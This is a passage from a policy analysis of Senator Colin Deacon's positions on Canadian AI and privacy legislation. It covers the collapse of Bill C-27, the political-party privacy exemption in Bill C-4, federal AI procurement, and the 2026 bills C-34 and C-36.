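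- **23 September:** All parties agreed to set the bill aside for a study of credit cards and return to it on 21 October. They hoped to settle the tribunal dispute in private in the meantime, as openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #135 for Industry, Science and Technology* records.
- **26 September:** Members discussed C-27 for a few minutes between Conservative motions on a green technology fund and electric-vehicle subsidies. The chair sent the officials who had come to answer questions about the bill home within half an hour.

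The committee did not return to the bill in October. On 21 November it confirmed that the study would stay paused until at least February 2025. C-27 died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025. The Hill Times later reported that the committee held 40 meetings between September 2023 and May 2024 and that the session ended in March. Both claims are wrong. The Parliament of Canada record lists 31 meetings in that period, plus the three in September, and confirms the January date.

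### Who or what killed it

Deacon blamed "bickering and gamesmanship" on the committee and "political indifference" in the government. He told The Hill Times that witnesses had largely agreed on how to fix the bill and that members ignored their solutions. He had "no question" that the privacy reform would have succeeded with more political will. He also accused the government of withholding its written amendments until the witnesses had finished. The minister had originally planned something close to that, but the committee forced him to hand over the text, and witnesses kept appearing until 14 February 2024.

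The last meetings support much of his account, though the parties disagreed about who was responsible. Champagne told reporters that the opposition had done everything possible to slow the bill for more than a year. Masse said the government side had been delaying, and the Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull denied that he had been filibustering, or talking at length to prevent a vote. These exchanges are in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Masse and Rempel Garner co-chaired Deacon's emerging technology caucus, but the cooperation he had hoped to build there did not carry over to the committee that could change the bill.

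Many critics thought AIDA itself was the problem. The day after Champagne's first appearance, more than 40 civil liberties groups, experts and academics published a letter objecting that the government had "shoehorned" AI into a privacy bill. They wanted the government to consult more than industry leaders, and they wanted rules that also covered government and security agencies. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group called on the government to withdraw AIDA, rework it and bring it back as a separate bill.

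Brandusescu and Sieber also blame the bill's design, arguing that its omissions, including workers' rights and independent oversight, led to the criticism and delays that eventually killed it. After tabling C-27, the government held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on it, but only nine included members of civil society.

Deacon's explanation fits the final deadlock better, because the parties were stuck on a privacy tribunal and never reached a vote on AIDA. But the critics better explain why AIDA was unlikely to survive even without that dispute. Gowling WLG found that harms from AI came up in 65% of the committee's meetings, more than any other issue, and the minister had to rewrite the bill's central definition. By September 2024, Masse doubted that the AI part could get through the Senate in time, even if Parliament ran its full term. He still wanted to save the privacy part, and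 Garon had long wanted to split the bill so that some of it could pass.

The government probably contributed to the delay by rushing. It saved a few months in 2022 by not consulting the public on AIDA, but the committee then spent 21 meetings on the bill before it could start voting on amendments.

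## Priorities after AIDA, 2025 and 2026

Since AIDA died, Deacon has put privacy law ahead of a new law on AI. In 2026 he also pushed for real privacy rules for political parties and pressed the government to buy more AI from Canadian companies. The government tabled a new privacy bill that June, without a replacement for AIDA.

### Privacy first, AI later

On 16 September 2025, Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, told reporters that he hoped to bring back the privacy parts of Bill C-27 by late fall. He gave no date for an AI law. Deacon told The Hill Times that Canada should "take its time to get it right" on AI regulation, but that updating PIPEDA was of the utmost importance. He said the rules on collecting and using personal data had already fallen behind the technology, and that Canada could not risk losing control of that data.

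This mostly fits with his statement in 2023 that pace was the biggest issue, though the two positions may seem at odds. The government had already drafted the privacy reform twice, whereas he had doubted that AIDA would pass. Delaying privacy reform also does lasting damage, because companies can use data for years after collecting it. The sandboxes and standards he proposed in 2023 could offer some protection while Parliament worked on AI legislation.

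Still, 39 months had passed since the government tabled AIDA. Without a deadline, "take its time" could excuse the same slowness he had complained about.

Tamir Israel of the CCLA wanted reform in the same order. He told the newspaper that civil liberties groups hoped for legislation on everything that fall, but that PIPEDA was their priority and any AI bill should be separate. He was more specific than Deacon about the content. He wanted Parliament to:

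- narrow or remove the exceptions in C-27 that would have let companies use data without consent
- treat privacy as a fundamental right, not something to balance against business goals
- set penalties that match the money companies can make from personal data

He wanted a future AI law to drop AIDA's exception for national security and borrow from the European Union's limits on facial recognition in public places. His first demand matters for Deacon's argument because a quick reform that kept the exceptions would give people less control over their data than Deacon wants.

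### What a privacy law would miss

Privacy law governs what companies do with personal information, but it does much less about AI that causes harm without misusing that information. The Halifax company's hiring tool could rely entirely on information that applicants had agreed to provide and still rank women below equally qualified men. Senator Claude Carignan raised a different danger on 14 April 2026, when he asked Solomon about Claude Mythos, an AI model that can find weaknesses in computer systems and that its developer, Anthropic, had held back from public release. Better consent rules would not stop someone from using such a model to attack a bank.

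Other laws cover some of these harms, as the law firm Osler points out in *Finding the balance* (2026). Human rights law prohibits discrimination whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Quebec lets people ask for a human review of some fully automated decisions. Since January 2026, Ontario employers have had to disclose their use of AI to screen job applicants. Osler recommends enforcing existing laws first, then adding targeted rules for real gaps and a flexible "backstop" law for unforeseen harms.

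An Ontario applicant would therefore know that software had helped screen her and could file a discrimination complaint, but she would have trouble proving bias from a single rejection. AIDA would have required the software company to look for bias. Deacon's order of priorities makes sense as long as work on that kind of requirement continues in the meantime.

### Political parties write their own privacy rules

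PIPEDA applies to businesses but not to federal political parties. In March 2022, British Columbia's privacy commissioner decided that the province's privacy law applied to those parties. The Liberals, Conservatives and NDP challenged the decision in court and lost in 2024. While their appeal was pending, the government tabled Bill C-4. Part 4 of the bill exempted federal parties from provincial privacy laws, retroactively to 31 May 2000.

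Under Part 4, each party had to publish a privacy policy and appoint a privacy officer, as federal law had already required since 2018. Each party decided what its policy contained. Voters had no right to see or correct their records, and parties did not have to tell them about a data breach. Senator Paula Simons, who spoke soon after Deacon on 26 February 2026, said the fine for breaking a party's own policy was $50 for a person or $300 for an organization. By comparison, the fine for jaywalking in Edmonton is $250. Deacon pointed out that one federal party had raised $28 million in three months.

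Deacon had set out his objections on 5 February. He agreed that parties should not have to follow 13 different provincial and territorial regimes, but objected that Part 4 removed the provincial protection without replacing it with a proper federal one. He wanted independent oversight and a duty to report breaches, and he thought the rules would fit better in the Canada Elections Act than in PIPEDA. He also complained that the Commons finance committee had spent less than 20 seconds on Part 4 and had heard none of the privacy witnesses.

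### Voter data and generative AI

Deacon had seen similar clauses in a 2023 budget bill. A June 2023 entry on his news page records his warning that foreign actors could feed poorly protected voter information into generative AI tools to interfere in elections.

A 2019 report by British Columbia's privacy commissioner found that provincial parties collected details such as voters' religion, ethnicity, income and job title, as well as a score for how easy they were to persuade. A foreign government that stole similar records on 100,000 voters could pick out the most persuadable people in close races and have a language model write each of them a message about their work or faith. At ten minutes a message, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to write to all 100,000, while a language model could do it in a day or less.

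In his 5 February speech, Deacon asked the Senate's legal committee to examine whether party databases posed a national security risk. His evidence was indirect. Party officials had assured him that they held little data and that it had limited value, but he doubted this because the parties had spent years in court protecting it. He also suspected that they collected much the same information as the provincial parties. He cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which political campaigns used data harvested from an estimated 87 million Facebook users, not from a party's own records.

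None of this shows that a foreign government has used a Canadian party's data, but without a duty to report breaches, the public might never find out if one did. That is a good reason to require reporting even if the risk turns out to be small.

### The Senate sets a deadline, then gives way

On 26 February 2026, senators voted on three proposed changes to Part 4, and Geist recorded the results. Deacon reminded colleagues that a proposal to put an expiry date on the 2023 clauses had failed.

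| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date for the similar clauses (2023) | 23 | 50 | 6 |
| Delete Part 4 (2026) | 23 | 42 | 5 |
| Add protections from an earlier elections bill (2026) | 19 | 39 | 3 |
| Make Part 4 expire after three years (2026) | 28 | 24 | 9 |

Deacon said he would reluctantly vote against deleting Part 4, though he shared the concerns behind the proposal. "If we delete Part 4, what next?" he asked. He approached the problem as a negotiation in which the parties wanted protection from provincial law and he wanted privacy rights for voters. An expiry date would give the parties their protection immediately, but they would have to accept better rules to keep it.

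Without Part 4, the 2024 ruling would have stood unless the parties won their appeal, and voters in British Columbia would have kept their provincial rights. According to the CCLA, the lower court had found that parties could comply with both the provincial law and the Canada Elections Act. But deleting Part 4 would have done little for voters in provinces without such a law, and the Commons was even less likely to accept it.

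The Commons rejected the expiry date on 12 March and told the Senate that the government intended to propose more privacy rules for political parties during the same parliamentary session. Pierre Moreau, the government's representative in the Senate, said he was not suggesting this was a promise. Senator Pierre Dalphond, who had proposed the expiry date, still thought the amendment had achieved its goal and recommended accepting the bill (Senate of Canada, *Messages from the House of Commons*, 2026). The Senate accepted the Commons' decision, and C-4 became law the same day (Geist, *Government Enacts Political Party Anti-Privacy Rules With Bill C-4 Royal Assent Sprint*, 2026).

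Deacon had predicted that a rejection would show the government did not intend to modernize the rules. By May, another bill again dealt with political parties' privacy practices, but Geist (2026) wrote that the government was again trying to shut down study and debate. The parties had kept their exemption with no expiry date, and the Senate had only a statement of intent.

### The government as a customer

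On 14 April 2026, Solomon answered questions about AI in the Senate. Deacon told him that outside vendors had developed nearly 40% of the federal government's AI systems, and that one in three of those systems held Canadians' personal information. Only 19% of the vendors were Canadian, while close to 70% were American. Three giant cloud companies made up a large part of the American share. The exchange appears in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

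About 13 of every 100 federal AI systems came from an outside vendor and held personal information. Deacon's figures do not show how many of these systems came from American companies or how sensitive the information was.

A vendor's nationality matters partly because of the CLOUD Act, an American law that can compel American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Solomon told another senator that storing data in Canada is therefore not enough if it is in an American company's cloud. He promised that the most sensitive government data would stay in Canadian data centres under Canadian law. For less sensitive data, the government might use an American service with encryption that prevents the provider from reading it. The government could still lose access to the tools it needs to use the data.

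Deacon also had an economic argument for buying Canadian. He told Solomon that the best resources for a business are "not grants and investments; it's actually revenue." Suppose a start-up makes software that sorts benefit applications. A $500,000 grant would pay its programmers for a while. A $500,000 contract would do the same and also give the company a customer who reports problems and a reference to show other buyers, while the government would get software it can use. This works only for companies with a product to sell. A firm that still needs two years of research may be better off with a grant or an investor.

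Solomon agreed on the need to buy from Canadian companies. He pointed to the government's "Buy Canadian" policy, its plans for faster purchasing and its agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. He also mentioned a $300 million fund that helps smaller companies pay for computing power and gives more support if they use Canadian suppliers.

Deacon then asked how the government would focus its efforts, since Solomon had criticized its habit of "sprinkling" money around. Solomon said it would build "pools" instead, by investing where Canada has an advantage and backing companies that could lead the world. That approach does less for the emerging companies Deacon had first asked about. If most contracts go to a few national champions, the government could end up depending on two or three Canadian companies instead of three American ones. Solomon had just turned to small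 businesses when his time ran out.

### What buying Canadian might cost

Neither man estimated the extra cost. If an American system cost $1 million a year and an equally good Canadian one cost $1.2 million, the government would pay an extra $200,000 a year for more control over its data and a stronger domestic supplier. That could be a good deal for a system that handles tax records, but probably not for one that summarizes public reports.

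If the Canadian system is also less accurate, the public gets worse service as well. Senator Paul Prosper told colleagues in June about a Canada Revenue Agency bot that gave wrong answers 67% of the time before it was withdrawn.

Guaranteed contracts could also undermine Deacon's argument for revenue over grants. Revenue is better partly because a customer can refuse to buy a bad product, and a company that expects to win because it is Canadian has less reason to improve. The government could reduce this problem by requiring Canadian control only for contracts involving sensitive data, making Canadian companies compete for those contracts, and choosing the best value for all others. This would also fit Deacon's long-standing support for competition.

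### The national strategy and the bills of 2026

By early June 2026 the government had published its new strategy, *AI for All*. Its six pillars are protecting Canadians and democracy, empowering people, spreading the use of AI, building a sovereign Canadian foundation for it, scaling Canadian champions and forming international alliances. Prosper discussed them on 9 June in Senator Rosemary Moodie's inquiry, a form of Senate debate that does not involve a bill. The pillars on a sovereign foundation and Canadian champions cover much of what Deacon had raised with Solomon in April.

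More than 160 academics, experts and organizations had objected that the 30-day consultation was far too short, although it drew over 11,000 responses. According to the Senate of Canada's *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Prosper also quoted Alissa Centivany, who criticized the strategy for treating public trust as "a means to an end". Deacon is partly open to the same criticism, because in February he argued that privacy protections would earn the trust Canada needs to benefit from its data. But he also wanted people to have consent and control, which would protect them even if they did not use more AI.

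Two bills followed that month. Bill C-34, on online safety, would require companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have a plan for conversations about suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step but said its effectiveness would depend on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). The bill deals with one of the gaps in privacy law, but its chatbot rules would not help with biased hiring tools.

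Bill C-36, tabled on 15 June, is the third attempt in six years to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026). It would recognize privacy as a fundamental right and raise the maximum penalty to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, and to $25 million or 5% for certain offences. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would take over private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner. The bill includes rules on automated decisions but no separate AI law, according to Gowling WLG.

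Bill C-36 gives the CCLA several things Israel had asked for, but it still opposes the bill. CCLA's *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act Erodes Federal Privacy* argues that many of the bill's supposed benefits, including the right to have data deleted and stronger protection for children, only restate existing law. It also says the bill does not properly address well-documented harms from AI.

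Deacon's main comments on privacy reform came before the government released the bill. On 5 February, he said he saw "strong signs" that consumer privacy was becoming a priority. He also warned that the European Union could decide that PIPEDA no longer meets its privacy standards, which would undermine Canada's trade agreement with Europe.

C-36 was still before Parliament when members returned in September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*. Geist expects it to take effect only around 2030 if it passes, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). That is close to the pace Deacon predicted for C-27 in 2023. The privacy reform he calls urgent would then take effect about ten years after the government first proposed it in Bill C-11.
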